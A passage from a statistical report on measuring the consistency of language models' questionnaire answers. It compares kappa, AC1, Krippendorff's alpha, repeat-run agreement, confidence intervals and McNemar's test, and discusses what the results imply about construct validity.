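The averaging matters. If the scores came from one form, GPT-4's kappa on the low-ambiguity scenarios could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.50. Even 0.50 is below its lowest possible kappa on the ambiguous scenarios, 0.58. But for Llama3-8b the two ranges would overlap, so it would be unclear which kappa was higher.

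The second assumption, equal pass rates, matters little. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives how chance agreement depends on the gap between two accuracies. For a fixed average accuracy, a gap of *d* lowers chance agreement by *d*²/2. With the match rate held fixed, lower chance agreement means a higher kappa, so the kappas in the table are the lowest possible. Kappa would be highest if every changed result had gone in the same direction.

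| Model | Low-ambiguity kappa: possible range | High-ambiguity kappa: possible range |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.11 to 0.13 | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| Qwen-Turbo | −0.08 to 0.00 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.31 to 0.33 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Llama3-70b | 0.00 | 0.68 to 0.69 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.26 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| Mixtral-8\*7b | 0.00 | 0.52 to 0.54 |

The ranges don't overlap for any of the seven models, so the six rises and Mistral-7b's fall hold whatever the two pass rates were.

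Rounding is a bigger problem. Putting GPT-4's printed low-ambiguity figures, a pass rate of 0.996 and a match rate of 0.991, into the formula gives a kappa of −0.13, which is impossible because two forms with pass rates of 0.996 can't have a kappa below −0.004. The table avoids this problem by working back to whole numbers of scenarios. Each match rate fits only one number of matches, and where a score fits two totals, the odd-and-even rule selects one. Testers could make this step unnecessary by publishing four counts: right on both forms, right on the first only, right on the second only, and wrong on both.

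None of these checks can show why a model's results agree more than chance predicts. A model that tended to choose the first action would do so in both of Li and colleagues' question types, which would raise kappa on the ambiguous scenarios even if the model had no stable moral preference. Scherrer and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the actions in both orders.

### Why a kappa near 0 may mean very little

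One argument for the match rate is that GPT-4 gave the common-sense answer on both forms in 681 of 687 scenarios, and it would be odd to call that inconsistent because kappa is 0. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

When nearly all the answers are alike, kappa depends on a few items. Llama3-70b made two errors on the low-ambiguity scenarios, each on one form of a different scenario. If it had made one of those errors on both forms, its kappa would have been about 0.67 instead of 0, but its match rate would have risen only from 0.997 to 0.999. A similar change would raise GPT-4's kappa on the ambiguous scenarios by less than 0.01. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems only where accuracy is neither perfect nor at the level of guessing. On the low-ambiguity scenarios, GLM4 and Mixtral-8\*22b fail that condition, and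 five of the other seven models come close to failing it, with scores above 0.97.

A kappa of 1 can also depend on a single story. Mistral-7b passed one of 20 unexpected-transfer stories in each option order, and it was the same story both times, so its kappa there is 1.

A kappa near 0 carries little information for GPT-4 and Llama3-70b, but it is informative for Qwen-Turbo. Qwen-Turbo gave 106 wrong answers on the low-ambiguity scenarios but got no scenario wrong on both forms. If the errors had been split evenly between the forms, about four scenarios should have been wrong on both by chance alone. More likely, most or all of the errors came from one question type. In the extreme case, Qwen-Turbo would have passed every scenario on one form and only 84.6% on the other. Its kappa is near 0 because its errors depended on how Li and colleagues asked the question, which is what a parallel-forms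 check is meant to detect.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), which examines kappa as a way to compare classifiers, makes the related criticism that correcting for chance doesn't make kappa independent of accuracy. The values kappa can take depend on the difference between the two accuracies. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* gives the upper limit as (1 − *d*)²/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is that difference. If one form is harder and its pass rate is 0.20 lower, kappa can't exceed 0.62, even if the model fails the harder version of every item it failed on the easier form. A tester who sees a kappa of 0.60 should therefore compare the two pass rates before attributing it to the model.

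### Kappa also depends on the answer key

With two options per item, kappa depends on which option is scored as correct, but the match rate doesn't. Suppose the tester recorded whether GPT-4 chose the first-named or second-named action, rather than whether it chose the common-sense one, and the common-sense action came first in half of the low-ambiguity scenarios. The same answers would still give 681 matching pairs, but GPT-4 would choose each category about half the time. Chance agreement would be 0.50, and kappa would be 0.98 instead of 0.

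The reverse can happen on the ambiguous scenarios. If the answer key agreed with every choice GPT-4 made on the first form, GPT-4's pass rates would be 1 on that form and 0.829 on the second. Chance agreement would then equal the match rate, and kappa would drop from 0.62 to 0. Kappa therefore depends on Li and colleagues' key, which is open to dispute because Scherrer and colleagues treat neither action in these scenarios as clearly preferred.

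Kappa on right-or-wrong results measures whether a model departs from common sense in the same scenarios on both forms. Kappa on balanced labels equals 2 × MR − 1 and measures whether the model chooses the same action on both forms more often than expected by chance. GPT-4's kappa on balanced labels falls from 0.98 to 0.66 on ambiguous scenarios, so Li and colleagues are right that its choices are less consistent there.

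But unlike "first-named", "agrees with common sense" has a meaning that carries over from one dilemma to the next, which is a good reason to prefer right-or-wrong kappa when the construct is agreement with common-sense morality. The match rate did fall, but that doesn't show that this attribute became harder to measure. The low-ambiguity set could hardly have measured it, because most of the models gave nearly the same answer every time.

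### Gwet's AC1 and Krippendorff's alpha

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a coefficient called AC1 to avoid the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for two categories is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average pass rate. The term is 0.50 when half the answers are right and approaches 0 as the answers become more alike. Gwet reasons that agreement happens by chance only when a judge is guessing, and that near-unanimous answers suggest little guessing.

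AC1 is lower on the ambiguous scenarios for all nine models. GPT-4 falls from 0.99 to 0.69, Qwen-Turbo from 0.82 to 0.39 and Mistral-7b from 0.98 to 0.19 (calculated here). These results support Li and colleagues' reading. But AC1 is stable because it assumes that chance agreement is low when one answer dominates, and kappa was meant to correct for the high chance agreement in such cases. Two independent sets of results with pass rates of 0.95 have an AC1 of about 0.90, and a model that answers "yes" to everything has an AC1 of 1 if "yes" is always the correct answer.

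Krippendorff's alpha, which researchers developed for coding texts into categories, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected after pooling all the answers:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

With two forms and right-or-wrong results, the observed disagreement is 1 − MR. The expected disagreement is the probability that two results drawn at random from the pool, without replacement, differ. Since alpha uses only the pooled total, the tester doesn't have to assume equal pass rates. Alpha calculated from the same whole-number counts equals the kappa in the MoralChoice table to two decimal places for every model. Alpha shares kappa's weakness when nearly all the answers are alike, and it is undefined when they are all identical.

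Alpha has the practical advantage of handling more than two forms, missing answers and graded scales. A tester can therefore drop a refusal on one form and keep the model's answers to that item on the others. But alpha can't resolve the disagreement between kappa and the match rate, because it defines chance agreement in almost the same way as kappa. Reporting the match rate, chance agreement and the four counts is more useful than searching for one coefficient that is right in every case.

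### Graded answers and the self-efficacy questionnaire

On a rating scale, a change from 60 to 61 should count for less than a change from 0 to 100. Weighted kappa allows for this by giving each pair of ratings a penalty. Li and colleagues use the squared difference, so a gap of 20 points counts four times as much as a gap of 10:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between paired ratings) / (average squared difference if every rating on one form were paired with every rating on the other)

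Li and colleagues compared the "can" and "cannot" versions of their self-efficacy questionnaire. Its six items cover live information, faulty user input, the model's identity as an AI, non-textual data, specialist questions and sensory perception. They subtracted each rating on the "cannot" version from 100 so that consistent answers would have matching scores.

The item on sensory perception says "cannot" in the original version, so it would be easy to score in the wrong direction. GPT-4's published kappa of 0.97 suggests that Li and colleagues avoided this mistake, which would have lowered the kappa to about 0.60 even if all the model's ratings matched (calculated here).

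The middle column below gives the standard deviation, calculated for this report, of each model's six published confidence ratings on the 0–100 scale. Li and colleagues publish a kappa for Qwen-Turbo but no ratings.

| Model | Spread of the six ratings | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44 | 0.97 |
| GLM4 | 35 | 0.93 |
| Llama3-70b | 33 | 0.92 |
| Mixtral-8\*7b | 40 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral-8\*22b | 38 | 0.88 |
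| Mistral-7b | 30 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-Turbo | Not published | −0.08 |

ChatGPT's ratings ran only from 40 to 61, whereas GPT-4's ran from 0 to 100, and this difference in range affects kappa. Suppose these ratings came from the first form, and that on the second form, after conversion, each model's three higher ratings fall by 10 points and its three lower ratings rise by 10. GPT-4's weighted kappa would be 0.97 and ChatGPT's would be −0.05, close to the published 0.97 and −0.01. ChatGPT's result could therefore come from modest changes to ratings that hardly differed from one another.

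It could also come from a much worse problem, a model that contradicts itself on every item. If a model gave 80 to every statement on both forms, its scores would be 80 on the first form and, after conversion, 20 on the second. Each pair of scores would differ by 60 points, and weighted kappa would be exactly 0. If the published ratings are averages of the two forms, such contradictions would also explain why ChatGPT's are all fairly near 50. The average size of the difference between paired ratings would distinguish the two cases, so a tester should publish it with kappa.

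Mistral-7b's ratings varied nearly as much as Llama3-70b's, so a narrow spread can't explain its weighted kappa of 0. Mistral-7b may have given every "cannot" statement the same rating, since weighted kappa is exactly 0 whenever all the ratings on one form are identical, or its ratings may have been unrelated across the forms.

Li and colleagues describe weighted kappa as not robust in small samples. For a short test of stories with non-literal language, they therefore replaced it with an agreement rate that gives full credit for identical scores and half credit for scores one point apart. They still used weighted kappa for the self-efficacy questionnaire, which has only six items. The agreement rate, however, doesn't correct for chance. If two raters independently gave 2 points to 90% of the answers and 1 point to the rest, their expected agreement rate would be 91%. The published rates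 for the stories run from about 86% to 100%, so they are weaker evidence of careful grading than they appear.

### Comparing distributions instead of single answers

For the same dilemmas, Scherrer and colleagues instead asked for several answers to each question and compared how often the model chose each action. They used three question templates. Li and colleagues later used two of them, and in the third, the model had to repeat its chosen action. They presented the actions in two orders with each template, which gave six forms of each scenario. At a temperature of 1, they drew five answers per form for the low-ambiguity scenarios and ten for the high-ambiguity ones.

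Their measure, question-form consistency, starts from the share of answers for each action on each form. The tester averages these shares across the forms, then measures how far each form's distribution is from that average:

question-form consistency = 1 − average over forms of KL(distribution on that form ‖ average distribution)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With two actions and base-2 logarithms, the measure ranges from 0 to 1. The examples below are this report's own calculations for two forms, and the match rate is what would be expected from a single answer per form.

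| Share choosing action 1, form 1 | Share choosing action 1, form 2 | Expected match rate | Question-form consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The third and fourth models have the same expected match rate for different reasons. One chooses at random on both forms, while the other has a strong preference on one form and none on the second. Question-form consistency distinguishes them. Scherrer and colleagues report it with the average entropy within each form, which measures how evenly the model splits its answers. An entropy of 0.7 corresponds roughly to an 80–20 split.

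Scherrer and colleagues found that question-form consistency across 28 models was about the same at low and high ambiguity, although most models were much less certain of their choices when ambiguity was high. This suggests that the lower match rates Li and colleagues found may have another explanation: a model may split its answers more evenly on a hard dilemma, and so match itself less often, without being any more sensitive to the type of question. The comparison is indirect because Scherrer and colleagues tested mostly older models, at a higher temperature. But it is a good reason not to attribute the whole fall in match rates to the change of question.

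Three small OpenAI models were confident on each form, but their choice of action changed with the form. Scherrer and colleagues read the answers and traced this to the order of the actions and to differences between the templates. They suspect that the template asking for a preference between two actions appeared less often in the models' training.

Question-form consistency isn't corrected for chance in Cohen's sense, so a model that always makes the obvious choice scores 1 on easy scenarios, as it does on the match rate. Scherrer and colleagues also recorded a 50–50 split whenever a model gave no valid answer on a form, so a model that never answered would appear perfectly consistent. Its entropy would be maximal, which is one reason to read consistency and entropy together.

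Small samples also lower the measure. If a model chose each action half the time on all six forms, its true consistency would be 1, but the observed shares would differ by chance. The expected result would be about 0.94 with 10 answers per form and about 0.88 with five (both approximations calculated here). These shortfalls are small compared with the threshold of 0.6 that Scherrer and colleagues used to classify models as consistent, but they are large enough to matter when comparing two models that both score around 0.9.

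## Repeat runs, small questionnaires and the direction of changes

Most match rates are calculated from one answer per item on each form, so the tester can't tell whether a changed answer comes from random variation or from the new form.

### Agreement between two runs of one form

*Repeat-run agreement* is the match rate between two runs of the same form on the same model. Take an item with two options, and suppose that a model chooses a particular option with probability *p* on form 1 and *q* on form 2. If the runs are independent, the expected match rates are:

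form 1 against itself = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

form 2 against itself = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

form 1 against form 2 = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The third line has the same shape as chance agreement, but here *p* and *q* describe repeated answers to one item, not pass rates over many items. Multiplying out, the average of the first two lines is 1 − *p* − *q* + *p*² + *q*², and the third line is 1 − *p* − *q* + 2*pq*. Subtracting one from the other leaves a simple result:

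mean repeat-run agreement − cross-form agreement = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*p* − *q*)²

Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6. On repeat runs, form 1 agrees with itself 82% of the time and form 2 agrees with itself 52% of the time, for a mean of 67%. The two forms agree with each other 58% of the time. The gap is 9 percentage points, or 0.09, which equals (*p* − *q*)². A tester who saw only the 58% might attribute the entire 42% disagreement rate to the new form, although repeat runs of the same form would disagree 33% of the time on average.

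The tester has to repeat both forms. If the tester repeated only form 1, the gap would appear to be 0.82 − 0.58, or 0.24. If the tester repeated only form 2, the cross-form rate (0.58) would be higher than the repeat-run rate (0.52), and changing the form would seem to have made the model more consistent.

The gap for a whole questionnaire is the average of (*p* − *q*)² across its items. A gap of 0.09 could come from a shift of 0.3 on every item, or from a complete reversal on 9% of the items and no shift on the rest. Small shifts add little to the gap because they are squared. If every probability moved by 0.1, the gap would be only 0.01. When an item has more than two options, its gap is half the sum of the squared differences in probability over all the options.

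With ten runs of each form, a tester has 45 pairs of runs within each form and 100 pairs across the forms. Comparing these pairs avoids the upward bias that comes from estimating *p* and *q* by the share of runs in which the model chose the option and squaring the difference. If *p* and *q* were both 0.8 and the tester had five runs of each form, the squared difference between the two shares would average 0.064, although the true gap is zero.

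### What sampling could explain in the published match rates

Li and colleagues report match rates but no repeat-run figures. For a two-option item answered by a single letter, their temperature of 0.5 squares the options' probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. An option with a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1 rises to 0.99, so sampling rarely changes the answer. An option with a probability of 0.6 rises only to 0.69, and two runs of the same form would agree on that item 57% of the time.

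Sampling could account for much of the disagreement on the ambiguous moral dilemmas. A model that chose one action nine times in ten on every dilemma, however the question was asked, would have an expected match rate of 0.82, close to GPT-4's published rate of 0.829.

Random variation between runs is a poorer explanation for the lowest match rates. When there are only two possible results, such as pass and fail, the expected agreement between repeat runs can't be below 0.5, because *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of one result, is smallest when *p* is 0.5. In the false-belief stories about mislabelled containers, the match rate when the options changed places was 0.30 for Llama3-8b and 0.40 for Mistral-7b. Rates that low suggest that the order of the options affected the results.

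Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran repeated trials of some of the same models on a different kind of question. They asked each model every question in a four-option general-knowledge benchmark ten times and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers were identical. When nine of ten answers are identical, 80% of the pairs of runs agree (calculated here).

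| Model | Consistent at temperature 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, instruction-tuned | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Mixtral-8\*7b had match rates of 0.55 and 0.50 on those container stories. The model repeated nearly all its answers at a temperature of 0.7, which is higher than Li and colleagues used, so sampling probably had little effect on those rates. It may have had more effect on Llama3-8b's. The comparison is rough because a model's answers can be consistent on facts but vary on stories, and only repeating the stories would show whether they do. Lin therefore requires both test–retest and parallel-forms evidence from studies that make claims about a model's own behaviour.

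### Setting the temperature to 0

Repeated runs often differ even at a temperature of 0, where a model should always produce its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different texts when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0.

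The cause was the load on the server. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Only testers who run the model themselves can use it.

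Questionnaire answers are less exposed to this problem than biographies. The 1,000 biographies were identical for their first 102 tokens, and at the next token 992 continued with "Queens" and 8 with "New York City". A one-letter answer has only one token at which runs can diverge. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities vary between runs and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Items on which the model gives two options similar probabilities fall in that middle range, and questionnaires about values and personality may well contain more of them than tests of knowledge.

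*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) makes a comparison similar to the one between repeat-run and cross-form agreement, but with free text instead of fixed options. When the researchers repeated prompts exactly at temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. When they altered the prompts, the shares rose to 0.57 and 0.27. Altering the prompts clearly increased the variation, but the baseline from exact repeats was already well above zero. These figures can't be converted into match rates because a single changed word makes a text distinct.

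Some newer models don't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes this limit for GPT-5. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to models, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sends. An old script could therefore request a temperature of 0 and get sampled answers without an error message. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says developers can no longer turn off that model's reasoning. Such a model may generate many tokens before giving a one-letter answer, and any of those tokens could lead the run to a different answer.

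Even if runs at temperature 0 were perfectly repeatable, using that setting would change what the match rate measures. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the model would choose the same option on both forms every time, and the results would not show the substantial shift between them. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the model would give opposite answers, and a trivial shift would count as a complete reversal. Temperature 0 shows whether the favoured option changes, but the tester needs repeated samples or the probabilities themselves to measure how far the model's preference moves.

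### How much 20 items can establish

Repeat runs don't add items to a questionnaire. Suppose the items are a sample from a larger pool of similar items that the tester could have written. The *true match rate* is the match rate over the whole pool, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample.

The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when every pair matches, because the estimated standard error is then zero. The American statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. For an observed rate *m* from *n* pairs, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

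[*m* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

When all the pairs match, the lower limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which is 0.84 for 20 pairs. A model with a true rate of 0.84 would still match on all 20 items about 3% of the time. The intervals below were calculated for this report from match rates that Li and colleagues published.

| Result | Matches | Match rate | 95% interval |
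|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, unexpected transfer, options swapped | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.84–1.00 |
| ChatGPT, imposing memory, names changed | 17 of 18 | 0.94 | 0.74–0.99 |
| Mixtral-8\*7b, imposing memory, names changed | 16 of 18 | 0.89 | 0.67–0.97 |
| Llama3-8b, unexpected content, options swapped | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.15–0.52 |
| Llama3-8b, human-centred values, options swapped | 40 of 57 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.80 |
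| GPT-4, ambiguous dilemmas, question type changed | 564 of 680 | 0.83 | 0.80–0.86 |

No model's results on the imposing-memory task are enough to be confident of a match rate of at least 0.9, because even 18 matches out of 18 have a lower limit of 0.82. Eighteen items are also too few to rank the models. The interval for Llama3-8b's match rate of 0.30 just includes 0.5, so the evidence against sampling as the explanation is good but not conclusive. A model that passed or failed each story at random would match on six or fewer of 20 about 6% of the time.

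These intervals assume that the items are independent, which is doubtful for questions about the same story. If a model misreads who knows what, it may get several related questions wrong together. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*c* − 1)ρ)

Here *c* is the number of items per story, and ρ is the correlation between item results within a story. The imposing-memory task has two stories. If each has nine items and ρ is only 0.1, the 18 items carry as much information as 10 independent ones, and the interval for 17 matches widens to 0.65–0.99. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be two.

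Two stories are too few to estimate ρ well enough to trust the correction. Lin advises researchers with few clusters (groups of related observations, such as the items on one story) to use bias-corrected methods or to check how the conclusion changes under different assumptions. Writing more stories would help more than either. The false-belief tasks reduce this problem by using a separate story for each of the 20 items, but the stories share a plot, and a model with one fixed habit may treat them all alike.

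Running an 18-item form ten times and reporting 180 pairs would treat dependent observations as independent, a mistake Lin calls pseudoreplication. The extra runs reduce the uncertainty about how the model answers those 18 items but add no information about other items. If the tester cares only about the items in the questionnaire, as with an established inventory that nobody plans to extend, the uncertainty comes only from sampling the model's answers, and the Wilson interval for a single pair of runs will usually be too wide.

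### The direction of the changes

Suppose two models each take a 20-item test in two forms, and both have a match rate of 0.70.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both forms | 11 | 8 |
| Right on form 1 only | 3 | 6 |
| Right on form 2 only | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong on both forms | 3 | 6 |
| Total score, form 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Total score, form 2 | 14 | 8 |

Six results changed for each model. Model A's changes cancel out, so its score stays at 14. Model B's changes are all in the same direction, so its score drops from 14 (70%) to 8 (40%). The match rate depends on the sum of the two middle counts, which are the numbers of changes in each direction, while the change in the total score depends on their difference.

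The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for such a difference in 1947. It ignores the items whose results stayed the same. If neither form is harder for the model overall, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The *p*-value for six losses and no gains is therefore the chance that six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. For model A the *p*-value is 1. With many changes, the tester can use an approximation instead, dividing the squared difference between the numbers of gains and losses by their sum and treating a result above 3.84 as significant at the 0.05 level.

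Llama3-8b resembles model B on the human-centred values survey. All 17 of its changes were losses, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.00002. The published figures don't settle how ChatGPT's 10 changes split between losses and gains, so its *p*-value could range from 0.34 (seven losses and three gains) to 0.002 (ten losses). The imposing-memory task produced too few changes for the test to be useful. No model had more than two, and even five changes in the same direction would give a *p*-value of 0.06.

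McNemar's test can detect an effect of the form without repeat runs. If the model had the same probability of a right answer on both versions of every item, sampling would still change some answers, but gains and losses would be equally likely. A large imbalance is therefore hard to attribute to sampling. A balance between gains and losses is less informative. If a new form raised the probability of a right answer by 0.3 on ten items and lowered it by 0.3 on the other ten, the expected total would stay the same and McNemar's test would probably find nothing. The gap between repeat-run and cross-form agreement would be 0.09. It would also be 0.09 if the probability fell by 0.3 on all 20 items, which would lower the expected score by six points. The tester needs both comparisons because the gap depends on the squared change in probability and so doesn't show its direction.

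On items without a correct answer, the tester can count changes towards the attribute, for instance from "no" to "yes" on statements about being outgoing, and changes away from it. For ratings, the tester can use the average signed change. The warning about related items also applies, because six losses on items about one story are weaker evidence than six losses on items about six different stories.

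### Stable totals from unstable answers

Classical reliability concerns the total score, which can be very stable even when individual answers change. Pinhanez and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-3-8B in ten runs at a temperature of 0.3. Its average accuracy was 0.590, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across the runs, but it gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on just 53% of the questions. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports a milder case. In three runs, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements. About 96% of the test cases were valid each time, but the number of valid cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the requirements.

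The length of the test explains much of this, because adding items makes the total score more stable without changing the match rate. Suppose a model always answers half the items correctly and has a 50% chance of answering each of the others correctly. Two runs of the same form will agree on 75% of the results on average, however many items there are. The standard deviation of the total score, however, is about 8 percentage points on a 20-item test and 0.8 points on a 2,000-item test, where gains and losses cancel more completely.

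A low match rate is compatible with high reliability in the classical sense. Suppose half the respondents in a population answer each item correctly with probability 0.72 and the other half with probability 0.28. Each respondent then has an expected match rate of only 0.60 between two parallel forms. But on 20 items the first group averages 14.4 correct answers and the second 5.6, so scores on the two forms correlate at 0.83. Psychologists would normally accept that correlation for personality research, but a tester who looked only at match rates might reject the test.

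Conversely, a high match rate can still allow a large change in rank. Mixtral-8\*7b kept 16 of its 18 results on the imposing-memory task when the names changed. It got 15 items right, and if that score comes from one form, its score on the other could have been 13, 15 or 17. GLM4 and Llama3-70b led the nine models with 16, so the two changed results could have moved Mixtral-8\*7b from just behind the leaders to first place or well down the list.

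The kind of stability a tester needs depends on how they will use the results. A tester who reports that a model scored 3.5 on extraversion needs the overall score to stay similar across forms, even if the answers to individual items shift in opposite directions. But if the tester quotes the model's answer to one dilemma, such as whether to kill an injured deer, that answer needs to stay the same across forms. A stable overall score on 680 dilemmas doesn't show that it does.

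## What a high or low match rate says about construct validity

If a model's answers to two forms of an extraversion questionnaire match more often than chance predicts, and as often as its answers match when it takes the same form twice, then the model has a stable way of answering the questionnaire. Extraversion is one possible cause of that stability, but there are others.

### From agreement to an attribute

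The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard account of how to choose between such causes in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Because nobody has a perfect measure of extraversion to check a questionnaire against, they proposed checking the scores against a theory that links extraversion to other attributes and to things people can observe. For example, extraverts should talk more in groups, and their friends should describe them as outgoing. Each link that holds supports reading the score as extraversion. When a link fails, the test may not measure extraversion, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have tested the link poorly.

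Cronbach and Meehl also pointed out that stable scores don't always support an interpretation. Stability counts in favour of a personality test because personality should last for years, but a mood questionnaire that gave the same result every week would be suspect because moods should pass. Almost any theory of almost any attribute would predict agreement between two wordings, so this agreement is weak evidence for one attribute in particular.

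The inference from "the answers agree" to "the model has the attribute" involves several claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The answers don't depend on the feature that the tester changed | Equivalent forms and agreement above chance | Both forms share a different feature that decides the answers |
| The model has a stable disposition to give these answers | Agreement under many kinds of change | The disposition appears only in questionnaires |
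| The disposition comes from the attribute | Agreement with other kinds of measure | Something else in the model produces the same answers |
| The score predicts what the model does elsewhere | Observed behaviour | The model answers in one way and acts in another |

A high match rate between two forms of a questionnaire can support the claim that a model's answers don't depend on the feature that differs between the forms. High match rates across many different changes can support the claim that the model has a stable disposition to answer as it does. They can't establish that this disposition comes from the attribute the questionnaire is meant to measure, or that it predicts behaviour in other settings, because both forms are questionnaires.

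A model's self-ratings can be consistent but still be a poor guide to its behaviour, as Li and colleagues' self-efficacy questionnaire shows. The "can" and "cannot" versions agreed well for GPT-4 and Mixtral-8\*7b, with weighted kappas of 0.97 and 0.90. Li and colleagues also gave the models more than 900 queries of the same six types that the questionnaire covered, and recorded how often they answered without admitting a limitation. GPT-4's behaviour generally matched its ratings. Mixtral-8\*7b had rated its confidence at zero for non-textual data and sensory perception, but it answered more than half of such queries without admitting a limitation.

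*From Prompts to Constructs* adds a stricter condition, which Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004: a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A model may endorse "I worry about the future" on every form, but worry in people presupposes a lasting self and an experience of time, and nobody has established that language models have either. The review suggests redefining such constructs for models, keeping their role in the theory but dropping what depends on having a human mind. A tester could, for instance, define caution as how readily a model declines uncertain tasks. Saying that a model is cautious in this sense claims less than saying that it worries, but the tester can check it.

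### Similar methods and different methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, but the methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Comparing a model's answers before and after a colon is replaced with a question mark is close to the reliability end. Comparing its answers to an item and a reworded version is a little further along, and comparing the item with an open question that a rater scores is further still. Comparing the model's questionnaire answers with what it does in a task that never mentions the trait is near the validity end.

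Campbell and Fiske also wanted researchers to measure several traits by each method. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. If they don't, the scores probably reflect the method more than the traits.

Li and colleagues' personality tests allow a rough version of this comparison. The researchers gave each model the Big Five Inventory and, for each trait, one vignette (a short everyday scenario). In the agreeableness vignette, a housemate has repainted the model's room without asking. In the extraversion vignette, the model is waiting for a friend at a party full of strangers. The models described how they would feel and what they would do, and GPT-4 and Llama3-70b rated how well each description fitted the trait, from 1 to 5.

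The two methods often gave different results. Mixtral-8\*7b, for example, scored 2.14 for extraversion on the questionnaire and 5 on the vignette, though the paper's results table lists the vignette score as 4.0, which is still extraverted. Across the nine models, extraversion averaged 3.15 in the self-ratings and 4.17 in the vignettes. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' self-reports are inconsistent with their open-ended answers.

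A difference in averages could simply mean that one method gives higher scores. The correlation across models shows whether those with higher self-ratings also had higher vignette scores (calculated here from the published scores):

| Trait | Correlation between self-rating and vignette score |
|---|---|
| Openness | 0.53 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.02 |
| Neuroticism | −0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | Undefined (every model scored 5.0 on the vignette) |

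Within the self-ratings, agreeableness correlates with conscientiousness at 0.93 and with neuroticism at −0.84. Different traits measured by one method are therefore much more closely related than the same trait measured by two, which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske warned about. The likely reason is that ChatGPT, Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b scored near the midpoint on every trait, with averages between 2.88 and 3.56, while the other six models rated themselves as kind, reliable and calm. The models apparently differed mainly in how favourably they described themselves.

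This evidence has serious limits. With nine models, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.67 to be statistically significant, and none of the four in the table reaches that. For neuroticism and openness, the published averages don't match the published vignette scores, so at least one of those scores may be a misprint. A single vignette is also a crude measure. The conscientiousness vignette describes a strange smell and a mist in a corridor, and any sensible respondent would raise the alarm. When the prompt described the opposite of a conscientious character, ChatGPT still scored 5.0 and Mistral-7b 4.5. The mismatch shows that the two methods don't measure the same thing, but the vignettes could be at fault as much as the questionnaire.

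### The square-root bound

Classical test theory provides an exact link between reliability and validity. Suppose that X is a questionnaire score and Y is some other measure, such as a rating of behaviour, and that each is the sum of a true score and an error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, the covariance of X and Y comes entirely from their true scores:

cov(X, Y) = cov(T_X, T_Y)

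To get the correlation, divide by the standard deviations of X and Y. The standard deviation of T_X divided by that of X is the square root of X's reliability, because reliability is the ratio of their variances. The same holds for Y, so:

corr(X, Y) = corr(T_X, T_Y) × √(reliability of X) × √(reliability of Y)

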